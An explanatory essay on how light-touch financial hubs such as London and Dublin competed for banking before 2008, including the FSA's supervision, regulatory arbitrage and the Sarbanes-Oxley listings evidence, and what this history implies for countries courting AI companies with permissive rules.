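# Light-touch financial hubs before 2008 and what they imply for countries that want to be AI hubs

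## What a light-touch financial hub was, and what it would mean to repeat one

A financial hub hosts far more banking, trading and fund management than its own residents need, because firms from elsewhere choose to do business there. Before 2008, London, Dublin and Reykjavik all sought that role, partly by offering light-touch supervision. Under this approach, the authorities relied mainly on firms' own managers and controls and seldom challenged how those firms made their money. Several of the banks they supervised then failed, and governments spent public money to contain the damage.

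Some governments now court AI companies in a way that looks similar. In January 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised "pro-growth" regulation and less red tape to attract billions of pounds of AI investment, as AFP's *PM vows 'pro-growth' rules to make Britain an 'AI superpower'* (2025) reported. His technology secretary, Peter Kyle, made the same case to bankers and technology firms at Mansion House, in the City of London. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025* (2025), he called AI the defining competitive advantage of the century and named the United States, China and the Gulf states as competitors. The UK government's press release for the speech, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, listed data centres and skilled people alongside lighter rules as reasons for AI companies to settle in Britain.

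A hub strategy is a government's plan to draw an internationally mobile industry to its territory. It need not involve loose rules, since a country can also compete on tax, electricity, universities or reliable courts. The narrower question here is whether countries that court AI firms with permissive rules repeat what financial centres did before 2008. Answering it requires a few ideas from banking and a rough picture of what an AI developer does.

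### Why thin capital makes a bank fragile

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014) illustrates this with a bank that has $100 of assets, $90 of debts and $10 of capital. If $5 of its loans went bad, that bank would still have $5 of capital, whereas a bank with the same assets and only $3 of capital would owe $2 more than its remaining assets were worth.

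| | Thicker capital | Thinner capital |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the loss | $100 | $100 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | $90 | $97 |
| Capital before the loss | $10 | $3 |
| Assets after the loss | $95 | $95 |
| Capital after the loss | $5 | −$2 |

Both banks still owe their depositors and lenders the full amount, so the loss comes out of the owners' capital. The better-capitalised bank loses half its capital and stays in business. The other owes $97 against assets worth $95, so it is insolvent. Its owners had a reason to hold so little capital, because a $1 profit is a 10% return on $10 of capital and a 33% return on $3.

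Capital is a source of funding, and a bank has already lent most of it out. The Bank of England's *What is capital?* speaks of making a bank "set aside" a percentage of its assets, but Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against this wording in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a primer also published by the Bank, because it suggests that capital is cash held in reserve. They also explain why a weak bank can fail sooner than its initial losses alone would imply. Doubts about its capital lead creditors to withdraw their money, so the bank has to sell assets quickly at poor prices, which reduces its remaining capital.

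Governments therefore impose a capital requirement, the minimum share of its risk-weighted assets that a bank must fund with owners' money. Risk-weighting means that a risky asset counts for more than a safe one. If the requirement is 8%, government bonds count for nothing and ordinary business loans count in full, a bank with $50 of each needs only $4 of capital for its $100 of assets. That is sensible if the weights are right, but if a weight understates an asset's risk, a bank can buy a lot of that asset and grow very large on very little capital without breaking any rule.

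### Writing rules and checking firms

Regulation is the written rules, and supervision is checking that firms follow them and judging the firms' risks. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* compares supervisors to referees, who enforce the rules of a game without playing in it. Unlike referees, who do not judge a team's tactics, bank examiners also assess how well a bank manages its risks and can make it change course, on the reasoning that no rulebook foresees every danger.

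So two countries can have the same rules and very different supervision, and a hub can be lax in ways its laws don't show. Adair Turner chaired the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's single financial regulator until 2013, and compared British and American staffing in *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's official account of what had gone wrong. He reported that one American agency alone kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size. Even after the FSA had expanded its teams in response to the crisis, a major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors, none of them permanently on site. Turner added that American banks had failed anyway, so staff numbers alone explain little.

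Turner also disliked the label, writing that "light touch" was a caricature and a term the FSA itself never used. But he conceded that the FSA had based its approach on the belief that managers and markets would mostly keep risk in check, and "light touch" here refers to that belief.

Principles-based regulation is different from light-touch regulation, though people often confuse the two. Its rules state outcomes and leave firms to decide how to meet them. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) compares it with "bright line" rules. A bright line rule might require a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day, while a principle would require the firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. The bright line rule is clear, but a firm can get around it by bundling small orders into one large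 one, and customers would sometimes do better if the firm took longer. The principle is much harder to get around, but nobody knows what it requires unless the firm, regulator and courts share an understanding of "fairly".

Principles need not be lenient. Black and colleagues describe how the FSA used its fair-treatment principle, backed by the threat of enforcement, to push firms into costly reform programmes without writing any new rules. Supervision based on principles becomes light-touch when firms decide for themselves what "fairly" means and the supervisor rarely disputes their reading.

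### Home, host and the looser rule

Bank supervisors mostly work within one country, so a bank that operates across borders has a home authority in the country that licenses it and a host authority in each other country where it does business. The standard division of responsibility between them comes from *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), published by the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies. A subsidiary is a separate company under local law, and both authorities are responsible for its solvency. A branch is part of the foreign bank itself, so judging its solvency falls primarily to the home authority, while the host starts out with the main responsibility for its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay what it owes when payment falls due. People who deposit money in a foreign bank's branch therefore depend on the competence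 of supervisors in another country. Because of this risk, the Committee advised hosts to discourage, or if possible forbid, operations by banks whose home supervision was inadequate.

Differences between countries' rules allow regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging or relocating an activity so that a looser rule applies while the risk stays the same. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, says it arises from the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. The term developed around the hubs. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces it to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and complains that writers have since stretched it to cover almost any legal avoidance.

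The Basel Committee described one version in a paper on consolidated supervision, illustrated here with invented numbers. A bank has $10 of capital and its home country requires 10%, so it can hold $100 of assets. It puts $5 into a subsidiary in a country that requires only 5%. The subsidiary borrows $95 and lends $100. If each authority looks only at the company it supervises, the parent still has $10 of capital against $100 of assets, made up of $95 of loans and its $5 stake. Both companies comply, but the group has made $195 of loans on $10 of owners' money, a ratio of about 5%, and the loans are no safer. The Committee's remedy was consolidation, in which the home authority measures capital for the group as a whole.

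Relocation can involve moving even less of the business. The BIS, the central banks' institution in Basel that hosts the Committee, describes "booking branches" that are often no more than a brass nameplate, with local agents doing the paperwork and managers elsewhere making all the decisions.

When several jurisdictions loosen their rules in turn because each fears losing business to the others, the result is a race to the bottom.

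### What a frontier AI developer does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Their work has three stages that matter for regulation. The first is training, in which a company uses large numbers of specialised chips, often for months, to adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well across many tasks. The second is internal use, which may begin before training is complete. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, while nobody outside the company has access. The third is release, when the company either sells access over the internet and keeps the weights to itself, or publishes the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot take them back.

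The stages can happen in different countries, since a company can have its head office in one, train in a data centre in a second and sell to customers in a hundred more. A government can regulate a foreign developer through a market-access rule, which applies to anyone selling in its territory, but such a rule does little to control a model that the company has not yet put on sale. Pre-deployment testing lets outsiders examine a model before release, but it depends largely on the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI agreed to give American officials early access to new models for national security testing.

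### One comparison, five claims

Arguments about AI often draw on finance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules* (2024) lists finance, medicines and climate policy among the regimes that people in British policy debates most often compare with AI. Critics of permissive rules use finance as a warning. Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, which summarises a working paper he wrote for the OECD, calls today's AI rule-making "a rerun" of the years before 2008. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) argues from the same history that industry bodies can help govern AI but cannot replace public rules. Tech Policy Press' *The AI deregulation agenda has helped create an AI bubble* cites Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who observed that significant deregulation preceded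 the three most infamous American financial meltdowns of the past century. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out any deregulation that was not followed by a meltdown.

Supporters of hubs also draw on finance. In *Why the world needs conservative statecraft to navigate the AI age*, Balayev (2026) argues that Britain's model for AI should be the "Big Bang" of 1986, when Margaret Thatcher's government deregulated the City of London, because it made the country indispensable to a global system as that system was taking shape. He wants Britain to write trusted rules and does not ask for lax ones, so his version of the lesson differs from the one that critics attack.

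Each side cites the part of the story that supports its view. The pattern can be split into five parts, each a separate claim, and a country could repeat some parts without the others.

1. Lighter rules attract business. Hub governments evidently think so, or they would not advertise cuts in red tape. But firms also go where they find staff, customers, low taxes and good courts, and Britain's offer to AI companies mixes all sorts of attractions together, so new arrivals prove little about the effect of rules. There is also the puzzle in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019): if arbitrage pays so well, why do companies not do more of it?

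2. Supervisors come to rely on firms' own controls. In 2007 the FSA promised "greater recognition to firms' own management and controls", and Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise* explained that well-run firms might see lower capital requirements and less supervision. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, later conceded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", according to Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*. What is hard to settle is the motive. The FSA may have deferred to firms to keep their business in London. It may also have shared a faith in markets that was then orthodox almost everywhere, in which case a country with no ambition to be a hub could have made the same mistake. Paech offers a third reason, that the firms simply knew far more than the people regulating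 them.

3. Risky activity gathers where the rule is loosest. This is a claim about which business comes, where the claim that lighter rules attract business is about how much. The loosest rule need not belong to a foreign country, either. Turner found that the growth in banks' assets before the crisis was concentrated in their trading books, the securities they held to buy and sell, where capital requirements were extremely light compared with those on ordinary lending. The equivalent in AI might be a line between stages: if rules apply only on release, a developer can do its riskiest work with models that it never releases.

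4. Losses fall on the public, at home or abroad. The Bank of England's account of 2008 includes several bailouts, the deepest British recession for 80 years and a million more people out of work. The share of such harm that falls on the hub's own residents and taxpayers (its local share of loss) matters a good deal, because a government that bears little of the damage has little reason to prevent it. Iceland supervised the solvency of Landsbanki, a bank that took deposits online in Britain. When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, the British government and the UK's deposit compensation scheme met the initial cost of protecting its British savers. With AI the harm might not be financial at all, and it could land in a country that never hosted the developer.

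5. A crisis brings tighter rules, which later loosen. Lo, in *If regulations don't bend, they'll break*, written as the tenth anniversary of the crisis approached, already saw governments rolling back the rules they had brought in after it. Not every change is easy to classify. In 2026 the Bank of England's *The bank capital framework* reaffirmed a benchmark of around 13% of risk-weighted assets for the banking system's Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, and in the same document announced reforms to make banks' capital buffers easier to use in a downturn. One reader will see a retreat there and another a repair. Rules for AI have so far not kept to this order. By May 2026, Paech notes, EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the toughest duties on high-risk AI systems, some of them until 2028, before those duties had come into force and without a crisis on the scale of 2008 to prompt them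 in the first place.

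## 1986 to 2007: how London and Dublin competed for finance

London was an international banking centre long before any government planned to make it one. From the late 1950s, banks there took deposits and made loans in US dollars, partly because American caps on the interest banks could pay did not apply in London. By the early 1980s, hundreds of foreign banks had offices in the City.

The London Stock Exchange, however, still restricted competition. Its members charged fixed minimum commissions, and outsiders could not take control of a member firm. Brokers, who dealt for clients, had to stay separate from jobbers, who held shares and quoted prices. The government's competition authority took the exchange to court over its rules, and in 1983 ministers dropped the case in return for a promise of reform. The exchange abandoned the last of these restrictions on 27 October 1986, the day of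 the "Big Bang". Large British, American and European banks bought most of the old firms.

Much new regulation accompanied Big Bang, which people tend to remember as deregulation. The rules that the exchange gave up were mostly private ones that protected its members from competition. In the same year, Parliament passed the Financial Services Act, which required investment businesses to be authorised. The Governor of the Bank of England defended the new system in the Bank's *The UK approach to financial regulation*. He argued that flexible but thorough regulation would prevent malpractice better and still leave room for innovation, and he wanted an effective system for detecting and prosecuting fraud. Balayev offers 1986 as a model for AI, and that model includes more law as well as a market opened to newcomers.

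Dublin competed mainly on tax. In 1987 the Irish government created the International Financial Services Centre (IFSC) in the city's run-down docklands. To get a government certificate, companies had to bring jobs and serve customers outside Ireland. Certified companies paid 10% tax on their profits, when the ordinary Irish rate was 50%. The centre drew fund administrators, insurers, the treasury departments of multinational companies and some specialised banks. The European Commission eventually pressed Ireland to phase out the special rate, and from 2003 Ireland taxed most trading profits at 12.5%, whichever company earned them.

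That year Ireland also set up a new financial regulator inside its central bank. The same law gave the central bank the aim of promoting the Irish financial industry, provided that stability did not suffer. Iceland joined the competition later, after privatising its banks.

### A regulator told to mind the competition

In 1997, Britain's new Labour government took bank supervision away from the Bank of England and began merging nine regulators into the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA got its full powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which came into force at the end of 2001. Parliament gave it four objectives, which were to maintain confidence in the financial system, promote public understanding of it, protect consumers and reduce financial crime. Parliament did not add financial stability as a separate objective until 2010.

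Besides setting the FSA's objectives, the Act listed matters to which the FSA had to "have regard". One was the international character of finance and "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". This duty was weaker than an objective. The FSA had to consider the UK's competitiveness when it made decisions, but it did not have to put it first, and it could not have used the clause to excuse a failure to protect consumers.

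The FSA also had to consider the responsibilities of firms' own managers, whether each burden was proportionate to its benefit, and the value of innovation. These other items on the list gave it a fair amount of encouragement to rely on managers even without the clause about competitiveness, so it is hard to say how much effect that clause had on its own.

### What ministers asked for

Finance mattered a great deal to the British government. Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), said in his *2000 Mansion House Speech* (Brown, 2000) that it accounted for one pound in every 16 of national income and more than a million jobs. He returned to the subject often. In June 2003, he said in his *2003 Speech at the Global Borrowers and Investors Forum* (Brown, 2003) that London had more foreign bank branches and subsidiaries than any other city and was the largest centre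 for trading foreign shares.

In May 2005, at the annual dinner of the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, Gordon Brown promised "a new approach to regulation" with "not just a light touch, but a limited touch", according to Management Issues' *Brown attempts to build bridges with business*. Critics have quoted the promise against him ever since. Accountancy Age's *Brown outlines new regulatory approach* reports his explanation that, under the old model, inspectors in principle checked everyone all the time and were limited only by a lack of staff. They would now go where there was risk, and there would be no inspection, form or demand for information without a justification.

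Brown repeated the line in Downing Street on 24 May, and the text HM Treasury published shows how broad the plan was. It promised a million fewer inspections a year and a quarter less form-filling, and would merge 29 regulators into seven. As an example, Brown said a supermarket chain might have to deal with 203 separate trading standards offices, which enforce consumer law in shops. He wanted to move away from the assumption that business, left alone, would behave irresponsibly, and said a firm's reputation with customers and investors shaped its behaviour more than regulation did. He discussed finance in only a few sentences, praising the FSA for already taking a risk-based approach and welcoming its thinking on how to "further reduce the burden of financial regulation".

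Most of the plan had nothing to do with attracting foreign banks. It also applied to food inspectors and tax returns. But *Britain's Leeds Reforms*, by the economist Bill Mitchell, quotes a speech in which Brown said that risk should govern even the decision on whether to regulate at all, and named financial services among the areas where the new model already applied. Mitchell thinks the approach was always going to fail.

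Two days after the Downing Street launch, Prime Minister Tony Blair gave his *Speech on Risk and the State* (Blair, 2005), which was mostly about school trips, compensation claims and vaccine scares. He thought public bodies had lopsided incentives, because people castigate officials who miss a danger and hardly ever reward those who decline to regulate. He mentioned the FSA in only one clause, saying that business saw it as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business by perfectly respectable companies" that had never defrauded anyone. He also noted that the OECD and the IMF considered Britain very lightly regulated by international standards, which is hard to reconcile with that complaint.

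Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, wrote to Blair within days. According to Accountancy Age's *FSA slams Blair over criticism*, he protested that the remarks were "damaging to our influence", but he did not argue that banks needed a tougher regulator. The fullest account of the letter, *The FSA's Defense Against Blair's Attack on it Shows Why the FSA Failed* (Black, 2015), is a hostile one by the American former bank regulator William Black. According to Black, McCarthy contrasted British and American staffing, as Turner later would, but gave an even lower British figure. The FSA's team for HSBC, the nearest British equivalent to Citigroup, had six people, none of whom worked on HSBC full-time or sat in its offices. McCarthy added that the FSA had cut its enforcement cases by two-thirds in three years, that it often dealt with problems by writing to chief executives, and that firms always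 rated the UK favourably when asked which regulator they preferred.

This letter is better evidence than anything written after the crisis, because McCarthy wrote it without hindsight. But he was answering a prime minister who had called him heavy-handed, so he had a strong reason to pick facts that made the FSA look light-touch. William Black reads the firms' preference for London as proof that they expected to get away with fraud there. The preference alone doesn't show this, because firms may also prefer a regulator that is quick, or a system where they deal with only one.

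The FSA refused a Freedom of Information request for the letter, then made the letter public with two sentences missing while the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act, was investigating. ICO's *Financial Services Authority* (2007) summarises his decision of September 2007, which allowed the FSA to withhold the two sentences. Black suspects that they were embarrassing.

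After 2005 ministers linked lighter regulation much more directly to competition between financial centres. In June 2006 Ed Balls, the Treasury minister responsible for the City, promised to do nothing that would endanger "a light-touch, risk-based regulatory regime". That October Brown told MPs that his policy for the City's competitiveness included a light-touch regulatory environment. In November, according to Mondo Visione's *Delivering Better Regulation* (2006), he told the CBI that the British approach rested on "trust in the responsible company, the educated consumer and the informed employee".

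Brown gave his last big speech to the City as Chancellor on 20 June 2007 at the Mansion House, where Kyle would later court AI companies. In *2007 Mansion House Speech*, Brown (2007) announced "the beginning of a new golden age for the City of London". He said that London handled more than 40% of the world's trading in foreign shares and more than 30% of currency dealing, and that 80% of its business was international. He credited the government with resisting pressure for a British version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the strict American law on company accounts that followed the Enron and WorldCom frauds. He gave this one clause, among promises on corporation tax, planning and a new railway, and spent most of the speech on schools.

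The opposition did not want a tougher regulator either. Jonathan Djanogly, a Conservative MP, wrote in an article on London's future that the light-touch approach was key to attracting international business, and he credited Big Bang with fending off competition from Frankfurt. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2009), which represents consumers within the regulatory system, wrote after the crisis that "governments of all colours" had favoured light-touch regulation.

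The FSA blamed this pressure in part for its own mistakes. In *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), it argued that if its leaders had proposed higher capital requirements or limits on banks' growth before the summer of 2007, firms would almost certainly have complained that it was harming London's competitiveness. This explanation is convenient for a failed regulator, but the speeches and McCarthy's eagerness to reassure Blair are on record as evidence of the pressure.

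The FSA set out its approach in January 2000, in a paper on regulation for the new millennium, more than five years before Brown spoke of a limited touch. Ministers in 2005 were pressing the regulator to take an approach it had already chosen further. At most, their speeches could have made that approach harder to abandon.

### What light touch meant inside the FSA

Turner's complaint that the "light touch" label was a caricature had some merit. He pointed out in the FSA's *Turner Review* that the regulator had always had clear rules, had made firms improve their management and had used its enforcement powers. McCarthy (2007) had made a similar point before the crisis in *Financial Regulation*, telling a British and American business audience that "light touch" and "principles based" were both myths. The FSA had eleven principles, totalling 194 words, but it also had 8,500 pages of rules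 and guidance.

He gave examples of the FSA's toughness. It had fined Citigroup £13.9 million over a controversial trade in government bonds, when no other European regulator had acted, and had fined Shell £17 million for withholding information about its reserves. It also regulated hedge fund managers, which no American law did. Two years earlier, he had told Blair how few staff he used and how seldom he brought cases. Both accounts can be accurate, since a regulator can punish market misconduct severely and still ask a bank few questions about its lending.

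City firms often found the FSA oppressive. The Independent's *FSA chief McCarthy apologises to City for watchdog's 'failures'* describes long-standing complaints of heavy-handedness, a dispute with the insurer Legal & General that went to a tribunal, and McCarthy's admission that enforcement had been unfair to the firms concerned. The FSA's light touch applied to one part of its job, judging whether a bank's business was safe.

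In that part of the job, the FSA acted on the faith in managers and markets that Turner later conceded, though it sometimes left that faith unspoken. It thought market discipline a better check on a firm's strategy than a supervisor, and it expected boards to strike a sensible balance between risk and return so long as the right systems and people were in place. Regulators elsewhere shared much of this. The beliefs had practical consequences that an outsider would not have seen in the rulebook:

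- Supervisors checked that a bank had defined its systems and processes properly. They seldom asked whether its business model was sound.
- When a bank proposed someone for a key job, such as head of risk, the FSA looked for dishonesty in the candidate's past. It left the question of competence to the bank.
- Supervisors watched firms one at a time, so several banks could take the same risk at once without anyone adding up the total.
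- Where the FSA did work on banks' capital, it put most of its specialists onto Basel II, the new international capital standard, and neglected growing risks in trading books and in liquidity.

According to the FSA's 2011 report, supervisors scored each firm by multiplying the harm its failure could do by the likelihood of trouble. They estimated the harm mostly from figures in the firm's own returns and judged the likelihood from its business, controls and managers. The FSA then sent the firm a letter listing its main risks and the actions it should take, and either asked it to confirm that it had taken them or trusted it to deal with them. A central department monitored capital and liquidity figures and alerted supervisors only when a figure breached a rule or triggered a warning.

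This kind of score depends heavily on how likely supervisors think a failure is. Everybody knew that the failure of a giant bank would do enormous harm, but the score stayed moderate if supervisors thought the chance was small. The FSA did not rate any of the largest British banks as high-risk until May 2008, when the crisis was already under way. Supervisors' jobs did not include questioning a bank's overall strategy, so they had little basis for challenging the bank's opinion of itself.

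The FSA promised lighter treatment to well-run firms, which it called the regulatory dividend. Royal Bank of Scotland, which failed in 2008, received a dividend in 2006 and 2007. The FSA later called the idea flawed because it had rewarded firms for meeting what should have been minimum standards.

Little of this reached the top of the organisation. Of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007, one concerned the soundness of banks. Of the 229 items that the director in charge of the big banks reported to the board, five concerned it. The board gave much of its time to the treatment of customers, after scandals over pensions and mortgages and the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life. McCarthy had also moved resources from banks to insurers, because insurers looked riskier. The FSA could have made all of these choices without wanting to please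 foreign banks.

The FSA told MPs in a memorandum that it aimed "to work with the grain of the market" and to write new rules only where markets had failed and the benefits outweighed the costs. It also accepted that some firms would fail. This was a reasonable policy for 29,000 firms, most of them tiny. McCarthy explained in 2007 that, for more than 95% of them, the FSA planned no visits in the normal course of business. Fewer than 1% had a dedicated FSA team and what the FSA called a "close and continuous" relationship with it. HSBC was one of these firms, but its team had only six people.

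### Principles and trust

McCarthy was trying to regulate more by principles and less by rules. He had replaced 57 pages of rules on money laundering with two, and he planned to halve the rules on how firms treat retail customers. He said that chairmen and chief executives liked this, but that their compliance officers and lawyers opposed it because they wanted the certainty of rules.

The legal scholar Julia Black offered an explanation for that resistance in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), where she argued that regulating by principles has internal tensions. Principles let firms choose how to comply, but a firm that cannot tell what the regulator wants may play safe and copy everyone else. Firms will not take principles seriously without enforcement, but a regulator that punishes firms too often for misreading a vague principle will drive them back to asking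 for detailed rules. Principles can also build trust between regulator and firm, but they work badly unless some trust already exists.

Black's argument helps to explain why the FSA's supervision became more lenient. To enforce a principle, a supervisor must know the business well enough to tell a chief executive that his reading of "adequate" is wrong. Six people working part-time on a global bank were badly placed to do that. Ministers made this weakness harder to see when they talked of trust in the responsible company, because they took for granted the trust that, in her account, a regulator has to earn and keep testing.

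### New York's alarm

By 2006 American financiers and politicians had begun to worry that London was winning. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a private group of business leaders and academics, published an interim report at the end of November. It found that the United States' portion of the value of share offerings that companies made outside their home countries had fallen from 50% in 2000 to 5% in 2005. The committee blamed excessive regulation and litigation.

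The consultancy McKinsey followed in January 2007 with a report for Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, and Charles Schumer, a senator for the state. Its consultants interviewed more than 50 leaders from finance, consumer groups and elsewhere. The report, published by the City of New York, called American regulation "a thicket of complicated rules", said Britain had a streamlined set of principles, and argued that flawed implementation of Sarbanes-Oxley had made matters worse. It recommended that America adopt a principles-based approach. The Blue Ribbon Commission on Enhancing Competitiveness, an industry body, soon cited the report and two other studies in support of a more "balanced" system.

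According to McCarthy's summary of the McKinsey report, London's attractions were a single regulator, measured enforcement and a habit of consultation, while New York was ahead on skilled workers but behind on law and regulation. McCarthy was flattered but sceptical. He pointed out that New York had declined only relative to its rivals. Over the previous decade, financial services had grown by 5% a year in the US and 6.6% in New York, compared with 3.2% for the whole American economy. One would not expect such growth if London had been taking New York's business on a large scale. He also rejected the idea that one city could gain only if the other lost.

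Another weakness of the reports as evidence is that they relied on the opinions of people who would pay less under lighter rules. Executives know best why they chose a location, but they have a reason to stress the law when talking to a commission that might get it changed. Answering the question required a way to observe what firms did.

### Did strict American rules send companies to London?

Company listings offered evidence of how rules affected where business went, because a company that sells its shares on a foreign exchange chooses that country's rules along with its investors, and the date of the choice is public. Researchers could also compare listings before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002. The act made listing in America markedly more expensive, while British rules stayed roughly the same. Blair put the extra cost of auditing at an average of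 $2.4 million a company, and said that firms with revenue under $100 million were spending more than 2.5% of it on compliance.

New York appeared to lose share offerings to London after the Act. According to George Osborne, then the Conservatives' finance spokesman, New York had 59% of global share offerings in the year before the Act and London had 9%. Central Banking's *The way to prevent American regulatory creep* quotes his figures for a later year, when New York had 6% and London a quarter.

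| | Before the Act | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 59% | 6% |
| London | 9% | about 25% |
| Everywhere else | 32% | about 69% |

Osborne did not give the bottom row, which is calculated from the other two. New York lost 53 points and London gained about 16, so most of the share New York lost went to places other than London. Companies in other countries were increasingly raising money closer to home, and the figures don't show whether American law was the reason. The choice of starting year also affects the comparison. The New York committee started from 2000, the top of a boom in technology shares, much of it in America.

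In *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?* (2009), Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz studied foreign companies' listings in New York and London from 1990 to 2005. They asked whether fewer companies were listing because the American market had become less attractive or because the companies that might list had changed. Large, fast-growing companies are the most likely to list abroad, so if fewer of them are left to list, the number of listings will fall even though each company makes the same decision it would have made before.

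Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the Act 20% of large foreign companies and 2% of small ones would list in New York in a given year. With 100 companies of each size, New York would get 22 listings. If the pool later consisted of 50 large companies and 200 small ones, the same rates would produce 14 listings (10 large and 4 small). Listings would have fallen by more than a third, though companies of each size were as likely to choose New York as before. To attribute any of the decline to the Act, one would have to find fewer than 14 listings.

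Doidge and his co-authors found no such shortfall. Once they accounted for company characteristics, the number of foreign listings on American exchanges after 2002 was about what the earlier pattern predicted. Listings on the London exchange's Main Market, its senior market, had also fallen, which would be unlikely if companies were leaving New York for London.

They also compared the market value, relative to assets, of foreign companies listed in New York with that of similar companies that had not listed abroad. The New York companies were worth significantly more in every year of the study, and the premium did not shrink significantly after the Act. Companies on London's Main Market had no premium in any year. They argue that a company from a country with weak shareholder protection commits itself to stricter rules when it submits to American law, and that investors then pay more for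 its shares because insiders will find it harder to cheat them. On this view, strict rules were part of New York's appeal to foreign companies.

Piotroski and Srinivasan reached a more mixed result in *Regulation and Bonding* (2008). They collected foreign companies' new listings in the United States and Britain from 1995 to 2006, modelled how companies chose between exchanges based on their size, industry, home country and the features of each exchange, and tested whether those preferences shifted after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found no change among large companies choosing between American exchanges and London's Main Market, but small companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM) became less likely to choose Nasdaq.

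That fits Blair's complaint about costs, since an audit bill of a couple of million dollars is trivial for a very large company but a heavy burden for one with revenues of $50 million. These companies joined London's AIM, which required no minimum size or trading record and relied on a private adviser, paid by the company, to judge whether it was fit to join. The companies that the Act put off also tended to have weaker governance. Lighter rules therefore brought London some business that would otherwise have gone to New York, but it came from the smaller and less well-run companies.

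The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because the first concentrated on the senior markets, and the second also found no effect there. Both support a narrow version of the claim that lighter rules attract business, but they provide little evidence that London overtook New York because Britain refused to copy Sarbanes-Oxley.

### What else drew firms to London

London had advantages that did not come from its regulators. Its working day overlaps with the end of Asia's and the start of New York's, so a currency dealer there can trade with both. Business was done in English, and companies from all over the world wrote their contracts under English law and trusted English judges to enforce them. From 1993 a bank licensed in Britain could open branches anywhere in the European single market, which gave American and Japanese banks a reason to put their European headquarters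 in London. Britain also taxed foreign residents lightly on money they kept abroad, which appealed to well-paid bankers from other countries.

Time zone, language and law can explain why London was big, but they did not change between 2002 and 2007, so its growth in those years must have had other causes. The euro arrived in 1999 and enlarged the market for European bonds and derivatives, much of which London handled. Companies from Russia and Kazakhstan began to sell shares abroad, and London was the nearest large market. Finance was also expanding almost everywhere. Turner traced that expansion to huge savings in China and the oil-exporting countries, which pushed interest rates down and led investors to seek anything that paid a little more.

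Clustering probably also helped attract finance. Banks go where other banks, lawyers and accountants already are because they can find staff and trading partners there. London's early advantages may have included its freedom from American interest caps, which first drew dollar deposits there. Even a small early advantage can grow for decades after its original cause has gone. This complicates both sides of the argument about rules, because a study of one law over a few years could miss such a slow effect, while a city that loosened its rules without a cluster might gain very little.

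The growth of hedge funds suggests that firms do not simply go where supervision is lightest. Britain regulated hedge fund managers while the United States, in effect, did not, yet McCarthy reported that funds with managers in Britain were growing faster than those with managers in America. He concluded that regulation "does not necessarily lead to depressed growth". FSA supervision may even have helped managers reassure pension funds and other cautious clients, much as a New York listing reassured shareholders.

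The effect of supervision is harder to isolate in Dublin than in London, because firms had several other reasons to choose Dublin. Companies that moved to the IFSC got a tax rate one-fifth of the ordinary one, an English-speaking workforce and access to the European market. The tax saving alone could have attracted firms that had no interest in how they would be supervised.

Listings were a small part of either city's financial business. A company that lists its shares abroad wants outsiders to trust it, so it gains something from strict rules. A bank choosing which of its offices should hold a large portfolio of loans or securities has less need to earn that trust, especially if lenders expect a government to rescue it. It cares a lot about how much capital the local rules require, and it can often change that amount by holding the portfolio in a different office, without moving any staff.

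## 1988 to 2008: how risky business moved to the loosest rules

In July 1988 the Basel Committee agreed the capital standard now known as Basel I, under which a bank's capital requirement depended heavily on how it classified its assets. Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and there were only a handful of weights. Loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of 0%, claims on banks in those countries 20%, home mortgages 50%, and ordinary business loans 100%, whether the borrower was a multinational or a struggling restaurant.

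A bank could therefore reduce its capital requirement without reducing its risk, either by moving a loan into a class that required less capital or by removing it from the calculation. The 8% applied to what was on the balance sheet. *The Economics of Shadow Banking* (Singh, 2013) points out that the capital behind lending elsewhere is much harder to quantify.

### What 100 million of business loans required

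Business loans carry a weight of 100%, so a bank that has made 100 million of them needs 8% of that, or 8 million, in capital.

Now suppose the bank sells the loans to a vehicle, a separate company it has set up to hold them, and promises to step in if the vehicle cannot borrow. According to *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), American regulators and most European countries for years required no capital against most such promises. In July 2004 the American agencies set the requirement at a tenth of the normal charge, or 0.8 million in this example.

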